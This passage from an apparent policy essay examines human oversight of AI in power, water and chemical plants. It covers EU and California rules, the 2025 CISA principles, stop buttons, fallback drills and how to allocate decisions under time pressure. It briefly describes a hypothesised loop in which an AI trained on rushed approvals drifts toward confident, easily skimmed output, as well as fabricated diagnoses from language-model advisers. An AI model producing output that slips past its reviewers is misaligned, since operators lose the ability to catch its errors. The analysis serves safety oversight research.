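| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Seconds to press a button, after which something else has to control the process |

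The stop button needs the most care because the "system" that must halt safely is the AI, and the plant may be in any condition when the AI stops. Google's data centres can fall back on conventional rules, but stopping the AI at the Japanese distillation column would presumably return the valves to staff who no longer adjust them every day.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to approve an AI's actions in a power grid or water network beforehand. It requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An infrastructure company could therefore comply by having a person approve each action or by having a person monitor the system and intervene when needed. The second option sensibly leaves room for actions that cannot wait. But the article doesn't set a response time or specify what the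 system should do if the operator doesn't respond. A company could argue that only lighter oversight is proportionate when a hazard develops quickly, while a regulator could argue that the speed of the hazard makes automatic protection necessary.

The Act separately requires the owner to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough colleagues to handle a queue of requests, but the Act does not specify this. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities.

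None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the amendment postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment also clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market.

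The European Union attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards. A rule about time would fit naturally in a standard, which could require owners to compare measured review times with the time available, much as nuclear plants do for manual actions. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued its own guide to the provision, the *Human oversight guideline*. A national guide can help companies prepare, but only a harmonised European standard gives those that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

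### The December 2025 principles

CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, with seven partners from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published voluntary principles for AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The principles are written for infrastructure owners and deal more directly with control-room work than Article 14 does.

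They warn that false alarms from an AI can overload operators, and that operators who depend on it may miss what it misses and lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They also expect AI to couple actions more tightly, which raises the risk of cascading failure. Tight coupling leaves little slack between one action and the next, so an error can spread before anyone stops it. Tighter coupling therefore shortens the available time in the earlier calculation.

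The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. This wording does not rule out a language model that only advises, such as the emergency assistant ERCOT has considered. But the agencies give the warning partly because fabricated information would mislead the people making decisions. A model that only advises is not much safer than one that acts alone if the operator has two minutes to check a fluent but false diagnosis.

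For oversight, the agencies ask owners to:

- list every AI component and whatever depends on it, and log the inputs and outputs
- define thresholds for safe behaviour, and monitor for drift in the AI's performance
- learn in which conditions the AI fails, and how its false alarms compare in number with real events
- involve operators and engineers in critical decisions.

When an AI only gives advice, owners can put that advice through their existing change management, the formal review of a modification before anyone makes it. When the AI itself updates the control logic, the agencies suggest adding points where a person steps in, triggered by a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change in the plant's state.

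Change management suits maintenance, but it is too slow for most upsets. The agencies' examples also concern maintenance. In one, a fictional company wants an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company caps data traffic at 80 per cent of the network's capacity and asks for false alarms to be rare, but sets no limit on how much an operator has to review.

The guidance discusses time mostly in terms of the AI's own delay. The agencies note that AI may be too slow for some control tasks, and they recommend limiting its active control without a human in the loop because of "safety concerns and latency limitations". This advice makes sense if it means that a slow AI should only make recommendations while faster conventional equipment handles urgent actions, but an owner who only added a human approval step would make the response even slower.

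The failsafe section is more useful for fast hazards because it does not depend on a quick review. Owners should design the AI so that it can fail without disrupting critical operations, and write procedures for bypassing or replacing it. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to systems without AI. The agencies allow a return to either conventional automation or manual control. In an upset, conventional automation can take over at once, while an operator first has to work out what the AI was doing.

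The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary information technology, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining an AI's reasoning are adequate for industrial plants. An owner who follows all the advice will have good records and a fallback, but will still have to work out whether there is enough time for a review.

### California's two bills

California came closer to requiring human approval for every action. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0. The bill applied only to state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure. Its latest text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 833*, would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve any plan or action before execution.

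An earlier version of California's SB 833 exempted existing systems if oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. The July 2025 version replaced this with a broader exception. If an agency's oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency would have to review the AI's actions periodically instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) describes the change as giving each agency flexibility to suit its circumstances.

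The bill needed some exception because, in the earlier example with five minutes available, requiring approval led to higher losses than having no review. But the bill's test concerned disruption to the AI, and almost any approval step disrupts a system built for speed. An agency could therefore have used the exception even for a slow hazard that its operators had ample time to review. Periodic review also comes after the action, so it can reveal a pattern of errors but cannot prevent individual ones.

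The July amendments also removed a duty to report AI failures. Reports would have had to cover how well human oversight had detected or prevented the incident, information that AI owners rarely publish. They would also have covered failures that needed manual intervention to prevent harm, so the state would have collected records of some successful interventions that accident investigators never see. The committee attributes the removal to concerns including possible conflicts with other bills. Industry opponents, led by the trade group TechNet, had objected that the reports would put confidential data at risk.

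The Assembly's privacy committee approved SB 833 by 15 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 833*, 2025). The appropriations committee then held the bill, and held it again on 13 August 2026, which normally ends a bill's progress for the session.

By then McNerney had tried again with a bill for power and gas companies, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. As introduced, SB 1011 prohibited these companies from using "high-risk" automated decision systems, whether or not they used AI, unless a person approved each outcome. The legislative staff analysis *SB 1011* (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026) warned that this could stop companies from using automatic reclosers and gas shut-off valves. A recloser cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line and restores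 it if the fault has passed. Some of the valves close automatically in an earthquake. Companies use this equipment because operators react too slowly, but the bill would have required operators to approve its actions.

McNerney dropped this approach in favour of one the staff had suggested, which was to have the state's utilities commission write standards for AI by January 2028. For a time, the bill also specified what reviewers would need. The struck passages in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* required that they have:

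- expertise in the part of the operation concerned
- enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the AI's output meaningfully
- authority to reject or defer it without adverse consequences for themselves
- freedom from workflows, performance targets or pressure that made rejection impractical.

These conditions address the weaknesses of oversight far better than a requirement for approval alone. Neither Article 14 nor the December 2025 principles requires that reviewers have enough time. The amendments of 18 May 2026 deleted all four conditions, leaving a requirement for staffing levels that would support "meaningful human review". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) suggests that the commission might have to decide how much review each use of AI needs.

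McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May, and it was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011*. Neither bill has become law.

### The case for requiring a person

Supporters of mandatory oversight first point to accountability. McNerney says that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". SB 1011, which several unions sponsored, originally required a licensed engineer to approve any AI output that amounted to an engineering decision. Unlike an AI, a licensed engineer has a professional duty and can lose their licence.

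They also expect people to cope better with situations that the designers did not foresee. The findings in SB 1011 describe the judgment of engineers and field staff as essential, and CISA and ASD's ACSC write that operators supply context and catch errors. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the OECD's 2019 principles present human oversight as a way to prevent problems when people misuse an AI or use it outside its intended purpose. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that backed both bills, argues that trial and error "is not an option with critical infrastructure" and that one serious incident would cost far more than the oversight.

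The last argument concerns the authority to shut down. A legal right to stop an AI, or the process it controls, strengthens an operator's position against a manager who wants production to continue. The accidents at Milford Haven and Marshall support this argument, because stopping would have worked in both. Time pressure weakens this argument the least, provided that the process has a safe state. It weakens the argument from novel situations the most, because operators take longest to recognise unfamiliar errors.

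### Approval for flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Agencies then adopt it with a false sense of security, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the results.

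In a control room, the argument would apply to an owner who wants to install an AI that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a rate no engineer would accept in a controller that acts alone. The owner might add a button for operators to approve the AI's decisions, and the regulator might then agree to the installation. If operators need six minutes to review a decision and have only three, the regulator has approved the AI because of a button that does not make the plant safer.

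The best reply is that Green's objection is to untested oversight. He would let agencies use oversight if they first justified the algorithm, showed evidence that the oversight works and obtained public approval. An infrastructure owner can more easily produce this evidence than many government offices can, because it can use a simulator to generate wrong recommendations and time the operators' responses. Under Article 14, oversight is also one safeguard among several, aimed particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. But the Act does not explicitly require an owner to test operators against a deadline, so Green's objection applies until a standard or a regulator requires such a test.

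### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

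The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show, which Htin considers a predictable result of long passive monitoring. But the driver also chose to stream the show, so the case is less clear than that of an attentive operator who failed to find an error in the one minute available.

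American courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden B was less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

Liability depends on whose burden of precaution (B) the court considers. An operator who has 57 seconds to review a plan that takes six minutes to check cannot review it properly, so the operator's B is effectively infinite and the operator should not be liable. The owner could have installed automatic equipment, bought an earlier warning or hired more staff, perhaps at a modest cost compared with the expected loss (P × L). However, Htin warns that courts may reason backwards from the accident and assume that somebody failed to take care. He adds that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

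The best reply to Elish is that the injustice comes from a mismatch between operators' responsibility and their control, which the law can correct while keeping operators in the loop. Htin would hold an owner negligent for putting a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities and training that person to handle the AI's failures. He would also presume a developer negligent when its AI causes unexplained harm, unless the developer had followed a recognised standard. Taking operators out of the loop would spare them some blame, but it would also prevent them from stopping a bad action when there is time.

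Htin proposes that systems in high-stakes settings deliberately slow people down, for instance by making them record their own reasoning before they see the AI's answer. This would be risky in a control room. In the tank example, a similar step roughly doubled the share of operators who ran out of time. If a court treated every system without such a step as defective, it could penalize an owner for leaving operators enough time to act.

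Current rules give operators little protection. Article 14 places its design duties on developers but does not prevent an employer or a prosecutor from blaming the operator. California's deleted clause would have protected reviewers who rejected the AI's output, but not those who approved it under pressure. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to log the AI's actions under a different identity from those of human users. This helps investigators establish who did what, but an approval still appears under the operator's name. If the log also recorded how much time the operator had and how many other requests were waiting, an investigator could judge whether a proper review had been possible.

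## Ways to divide decisions between operators and automatic systems

The alternatives to having operators approve every recommendation let them use their judgment when they have time, either before an upset or after the system has acted. A plant can use several of these alternatives at once. Most plants already do so with conventional equipment, since automatic trips act without approval while operators have time to plan the next day's production.

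### Protection that the AI cannot overrule

For the fastest hazards, owners can leave the AI out of the decision. A trip like those described earlier shuts equipment down when its own sensor's reading crosses a limit that the AI cannot change, and the operator learns of the shutdown afterwards. According to *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, such shutdown systems bring a chemical unit to a safe or stable state within seconds to tens of seconds. Electrical protection systems act faster.

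Independent protection also limits the harm from wrong AI actions, because many of them end in a trip instead of an accident. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. This arrangement has the longest record in industry of all the arrangements, but it protects only against hazards that the designers foresaw.

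Each needless trip reduces production and leads to a restart, which can be riskier than the trip. At Marshall, most of the oil spilled during the two restarts.

### Actions approved in advance

An owner can also have people review the AI's possible actions before any upset:

1. Engineers and operators list the actions the AI may take, with a range, a maximum rate of change and the conditions for each.
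2. They test the list in a simulator, including with false sensor readings.
3. During an upset, the AI chooses from the list, and a separate conventional program blocks anything outside it.
4. The operator sees what the AI did and reviews the log when the plant is stable.

Letting an automatic system act within set limits suits hazards that leave seconds to several minutes to respond, provided that engineers know the remedies beforehand. Google's cooling system works roughly this way, but the published result is an energy saving, which doesn't show how many bad actions the limits blocked.

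People can review single actions this way more easily than combinations. Ten permitted actions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and two switching moves that are harmless separately may overload a line together. The total change needs a limit as well as each step, because ten successive increases of 5 per cent compound to 63 per cent. In Spain, operators reduced the oscillations by following an agreed protocol, but this also raised the voltage. An owner also has to specify when each permission lapses and revise the list whenever the plant changes.

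### Acting first and reversing later

If an action is easy to undo, the AI can take it at once. A display then shows the operator what has changed and how much time is left to undo it. The operator reviews the action and keeps or undoes it. The operator's deadline depends on how long a wrong action can stand before its harm becomes permanent.

Suppose that a wrong action does damage a per minute while it stands, that the hazard does damage n per minute while nobody takes a correct action, and that a review takes T minutes. With a share e of wrong recommendations, acting first costs e × a × T during the review, and waiting costs (1 − e) × n × T. The review time cancels out, so acting first is better if:

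a ÷ n < (1 − e) ÷ e

If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, acting first is better than waiting as long as a wrong action does less than 19 times as much damage per minute as the hazard. The limit is lower if a wrong action also does permanent damage R, which adds e × R to the expected harm of acting first however quickly the operator responds. At the same error rate, if a wrong action and the hazard do equal damage per minute and a review takes six minutes, acting first is better only while R is less than 108 minutes' worth of the hazard's damage. The model assumes that harm builds up gradually, so it does not apply to an explosion.

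Few industrial actions are fully reversible. Operators can often reconnect a power line in moments, but they can start a large motor only a few times an hour. Closing a valve too fast in a long pipe causes a pressure wave, and reopening the valve does not undo the damage. The laboratory experiments also did not test whether people undo a wrong action as readily as they refuse to approve one. They might not, because undoing it means interfering with a plant that seems to be running.

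### Gaining time

Owners can slow the hazard with larger tanks, more reserve generation or wider margins between normal operation and the limit. This works best for hazards that grow steadily over minutes or hours. The evidence for it comes mostly from physics, so it does not depend on how well people perform under pressure.

Automatic equipment can also give operators more time by reducing the flow before anyone has diagnosed the fault. In the tank example, the alarm sounds with 150 cubic metres of space left, and the operator has 10 minutes to review the AI's advice. If the controls halve the inflow as soon as the alarm sounds, the operator has nearly 25 minutes. On the assumed curve with a median of 6 minutes, timeouts fall from about 15 per cent to well under 1 per cent. The operator still makes the main decision, and the only loss from a false alarm is some throughput.

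More storage costs money and may make an accident worse, because a larger tank of toxic liquid can spill more. Owners can also use up a margin by running the plant harder.

### Earlier warnings and quicker checks

An AI that only warns can give operators more time to decide. It forecasts a problem and shows them the few readings behind the forecast, an independent reading that would differ if the forecast were wrong, and the time left until the Last Time To Decide. For a tank, the independent reading could be the difference between measured inflow and outflow, which the displays at Milford Haven did not show.

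This suits slow hazards and those with a long build-up, such as the weakening of the Spanish grid before its final minute. The battlefield-map experiment supports one-click checks, though its rule was simpler than those a plant usually offers. More explanation is not necessarily better. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that explanations can be wrong and increase misplaced trust. They suggest having software check whatever requires no judgment, so the operator has less to verify.

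False alarms are the main drawback. If one real upset occurs every 1,000 hours, and the AI detects 95 per cent of upsets but gives a false warning in 1 per cent of quiet hours, it will produce about ten false warnings for each correct one. An owner could reduce the burden by using early warnings only for minor precautions, such as connecting a reserve or calling a second operator, and waiting for stronger evidence before interrupting production.

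### Setting only goals and limits

In a human-in-command arrangement, the AI makes individual decisions, and people study the results over days or weeks and adjust its goals and limits. Nobody has to review decisions during an upset, so the arrangement can work at any speed, but corrections come too late for the event that revealed the need for them.

The distillation column in Japan and Google's data centres show that owners can run equipment this way for long periods, although the companies themselves reported the benefits. The difficulty is writing instructions that remain right in conditions nobody expected. An AI told to minimise power cuts might cut off one hospital to keep many small customers supplied, unless somebody has given the hospital priority. This arrangement also worsens the out-of-the-loop problem.

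### How pilots came to follow the machine

Airliners have an airborne collision-avoidance system (ACAS), commonly the version called TCAS II, whose instructions can take precedence over a human controller's. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until the closest approach. If a collision is possible, it first warns the pilots about the other aircraft. Between 35 and 15 seconds before the closest approach, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, the two systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

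When an automatic collision-avoidance system instructs a pilot to manoeuvre, the pilot has to begin within five seconds. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, argued that consulting the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. This arrangement is almost the opposite of having a human in the loop, because the pilot carries out the system's instruction without reviewing it.

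BFU investigated the collision near Überlingen on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people aboard a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154. One controller was doing several jobs on a night shift, without the visual display that would have warned him of the conflict. He had about three and a half minutes to separate the aircraft after the Tupolev's first call, but he was busy with another flight and gave the instruction a minute too late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend just before their collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. They followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. Neither crew could judge the other's path by sight in the dark.

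The rule that pilots should follow the advisory predates this accident. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had circulated it in August 1997 in its training objectives for pilots. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*, a letter of 30 August 2002, repeated the guidance and asked governments to make sure that airlines stressed it. The letter followed an investigation report on a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 and mentioned the German inquiry, which was still under way. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), controllers' instructions had conflicted with the advisories in both cases, and crews had manoeuvred against the advisories.

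The two accidents led ICAO to turn existing training advice into an explicit operating procedure in 2003. It requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that BFU found ICAO's earlier rules ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

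Under the procedure, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller also must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot returns to the original clearance. According to *ACAS*, guidance for controllers, the controller is no longer responsible for separating the aircraft during that period. A similar rule would help in a control room, where an operator, an AI and a trip system could otherwise work against each other. Engineers have also ranked an aircraft's automatic warnings, giving those about the ground and wind shear precedence over those about other aircraft.

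An automatic system can be worse than none if operators only partly follow it. ICAO's training objectives explain that a crew who ignore a collision-avoidance advisory restrict the options of the other aircraft's system, making it less effective than if their own aircraft had no equipment. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* similarly found that poor responses by pilots would seriously degrade the safety benefit. Pilots do not always comply even when the rule is clear. The aviation journalist Learmount describes a Boeing 767 pilot who followed a controller's instruction to climb despite an advisory to descend, and passed an Airbus with 400 feet of vertical and half a kilometre of horizontal separation.

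TCAS II, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is a better precedent for independent protection systems than for requiring operators to obey AI advisers. It is conventional automation with one task, a short list of vertical manoeuvres and its own source of data, and pilots train to respond to it. After the danger has passed, they can usually return to their previous altitude. A general AI adviser for a power grid has a much wider choice of actions and can be wrong in more ways, and operators may be unable to undo the result.

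### The 2026 proposals and their evidence

Sharma and Pursiainen match the form of human oversight to the task. They would let systems act alone to balance electrical loads within milliseconds or stop a cascading failure, with conventional safeguards in place. People would supervise steady operation, approve steps to restore or reconfigure service, and set the strategy in a crisis.

These categories can conflict, as Stewart and colleagues' proposals can, because stopping a cascade may require reconfiguring the grid. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) grades authority by risk and would restrict AI to a supporting role in high-risk operations, which leaves the same problem. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest that systems switch between modes, but an operator would then need time to find out which mode applies.

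*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. For very fast hazards, the systemic layer may be the only one in which people can exercise judgment. A circuit breaker opens too quickly for anyone to review the decision first, but an engineer can examine a month of operations and correct a bad setting before the next fault.

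They also say that oversight works only if the information is available and the overseer notices it, interprets it correctly, is able to act and has a feasible action. In the accidents described earlier, oversight failed at different points. FirstEnergy's operators lacked the information, Enbridge's staff misinterpreted it, and Spain's operators had no feasible action left in the final minute. More training on interpretation would have done little to help the operators at FirstEnergy or in Spain.

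Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, makes people worse at it. People who approve request after request stop reading closely, and people who delegate the underlying work lose practice. There may also be a feedback loop if developers train an AI on users' approvals. A tired user's quick approval then rewards output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so the AI produces more of it, and the next review is likely to be even less careful.

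Their evidence comes mostly from software development, writing and other office work, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Plant operators may be better protected because they train on simulators and follow formal procedures. But Bainbridge's original argument about skill loss was about process operators, so there is little reason to assume they are immune. An owner who retrains an AI on operators' approvals should at least check afterwards whether those approvals were right.

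| Recommendation | What is known about its effect |
|---|---|
| Conventional safety functions around the AI, noted by Sharma and Pursiainen | Long use in industry, mostly around conventional controls |
| Four modes of oversight, from Sharma and Pursiainen | They report no tests |
| A template for documenting oversight, from Gaube and colleagues | They filled it in for four fields, including air traffic control, but did not measure errors |
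| Recording a judgment before seeing the advice, from Mitchell and colleagues | Laboratory results are mixed, and the step takes time |
| Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, from Mitchell and colleagues | They cite earlier research but report no control-room trial |
| Breaks, rotation and practice without AI, from Mitchell and colleagues | They draw on research into fatigue and skill but report no control-room trial |
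| Tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise, from Mitchell and colleagues | New and untried |

Gaube and colleagues' template can help find a flaw on paper. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two people shared the oversight role and each might leave the decision to the other. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers amounts to workplace surveillance, and that any target can distort behaviour. For example, operators who know that their employer measures review time could wait before clicking.

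### Objections to automating more

Engineers can reduce false trips by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose each sensor misses one real hazard in 100 and has a 1 per cent chance of a false reading in any week. A single sensor causes a false trip about every two years. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, one hazard in 10,000 goes undetected, but false trips double to about one a year. If two out of three sensors have to agree, about 3 hazards in 10,000 go undetected, and false trips occur only about once in 60 years.

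These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If 5 per cent of the missed detections come from a fault that affects all three, such as a wrong calibration, the rate of missed hazards rises to about 8 in 10,000. The shared fault causes most of these misses, so adding more identical sensors would hardly help. An AI can introduce shared faults on a larger scale, because one model may run at hundreds of sites and make the same mistake at all of them. The early generator trips in Spain showed that many simultaneous disconnections can badly disrupt a grid.

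Some services cannot safely shut down. A hospital needs continuous electricity, so its automatic equipment has to transfer the load to batteries and generators. A grid operator may have to black out one district to keep the rest of the grid running. Equipment can cut the power quickly, but somebody has to decide beforehand which customers will lose it. Because that decision depends on whose interests matter most, the owner should not leave it to whoever configures the software.

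Automation can also leave operators unable to run the plant when the automated system fails. Independent protection does not solve this, because it can stop a process but cannot run it for days afterwards. The owner of a chemical plant may be able to accept a long shutdown, but a city needs drinking water while engineers repair the AI.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

The essay on human fallback, which is mainly about chemical plants, proposes that institutions prove they can operate for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits. Operators would turn the AI off, or restrict it to giving advice, if its data were corrupted, its behaviour became unstable or its recommendations conflicted with what they saw. They would not need permission from a distant AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep it off. Cybersecurity staff could investigate but not veto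 an urgent safety decision.

Operators running the plant without AI would still have control systems, alarms and shutdown equipment. Engineers would have to find the cause of the failure and validate the AI system. The AI would then return as an adviser while operators continued to run the plant, before it regained control.

The proposal is right that owners should demonstrate a fallback before they rely on it. A 72-hour exercise would span six 12-hour shifts, so it would also test handovers, which failed at Marshall. But no experiment or calculation supports the figure of 72 hours. The essay's example is a hypothetical exercise at a distillation column where a junior operator has never worked without the optimiser. It shows what a drill might reveal but not how common the problem is.

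For fast hazards, the first few minutes matter more than the remaining three days. The essay gives 30 minutes as an example target for reaching stable manual control. In the tank example, the tank overflows 15 minutes after the alarm, so a plant could meet that target and still have an accident. The owner should base the target on the time available, or install automatic equipment that holds the process steady until the operator is ready.

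Owners also need to test both an unexpected failure and prolonged operation without the AI. They can safely simulate an unexpected failure with false readings and a sudden loss of the AI. To test prolonged operation, they could run the real plant without AI during a quiet period, with automatic protection still active. An announced exercise in mild weather would prove little about a cyberattack during a heatwave. A reader of the essay asked for the costs and benefits of each additional drill in different sectors, but the author had no estimate yet. Until there is one, owners could sensibly start with short drills for the hazards that leave the least time to respond, then add occasional exercises across several shifts.

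### One pump station, decision by decision

In this hypothetical example, a station pumps drinking water through a long main to a reservoir that can supply the town for six hours. A separate booster pump supplies a hospital directly, and the hospital's water pressure becomes too low three minutes after that pump stops.

Assuming, as before, that the operator takes a median of 6 minutes to review AI advice, the time limit for approval must be about 14 minutes to keep timeouts below 5 per cent. Actions that cannot wait that long therefore go ahead without approval.

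| Decision | Available time | Can operators undo it? | Who or what decides | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a main pump when pressure passes the limit | Seconds | Yes, by restarting it | Independent protection | The trip does not wait |
| Start the hospital's standby booster | 3 minutes | Yes | Conventional controls; the operator can reverse it | The controls do not wait |
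| Adjust pump speeds | 5 minutes | Yes | The AI, within limits approved in advance | Conventional controls hold the last permitted speed |
| Stop the main pumps on signs of a burst main | 10 minutes | Yes, and the town has water for six hours | The AI, at once; the operator reviews it | The pumps stay off |
| Warn residents not to drink the water | 40 minutes | No | The operator, after checking a second instrument | The warning goes out |
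| Restart the pumps after a suspected burst | 5 hours | No, if the main is broken | The operator, after someone has inspected the main | The pumps stay off and a supervisor takes over |
| Set tomorrow's pumping schedule | 12 hours | Mostly | The operator | Today's schedule repeats |
| Change the AI's limits | Weeks | Usually | Engineers and operators together | The old limits stay |

Stopping and restarting water pumps need different rules. A needless stop does little harm while the reservoir is full, but a mistaken restart could pump water into a broken main and wash away the ground under a road. Pressure readings alone therefore don't justify a restart.

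If no operator responds in time, the system sends the warning to residents, because illness would be worse than an unnecessary warning. If no operator approves the restart, the pumps stay off, which is safe only while the reservoir has water. The supervisor takes over when an hour's supply is left, and must already have a plan for tankers or a connection to a neighbouring network.

A storm might trigger several of these decisions at once, but only the warning to residents needs the operator's approval within an hour, so it does not have to wait behind the others. The owner should still time the check in a drill. If someone has to fetch a water sample and the median time for the check rises to 25 minutes, about 17 per cent of warnings would go out before the operator had decided. The owner would then need a faster instrument or a storage tank between the station and the first house.
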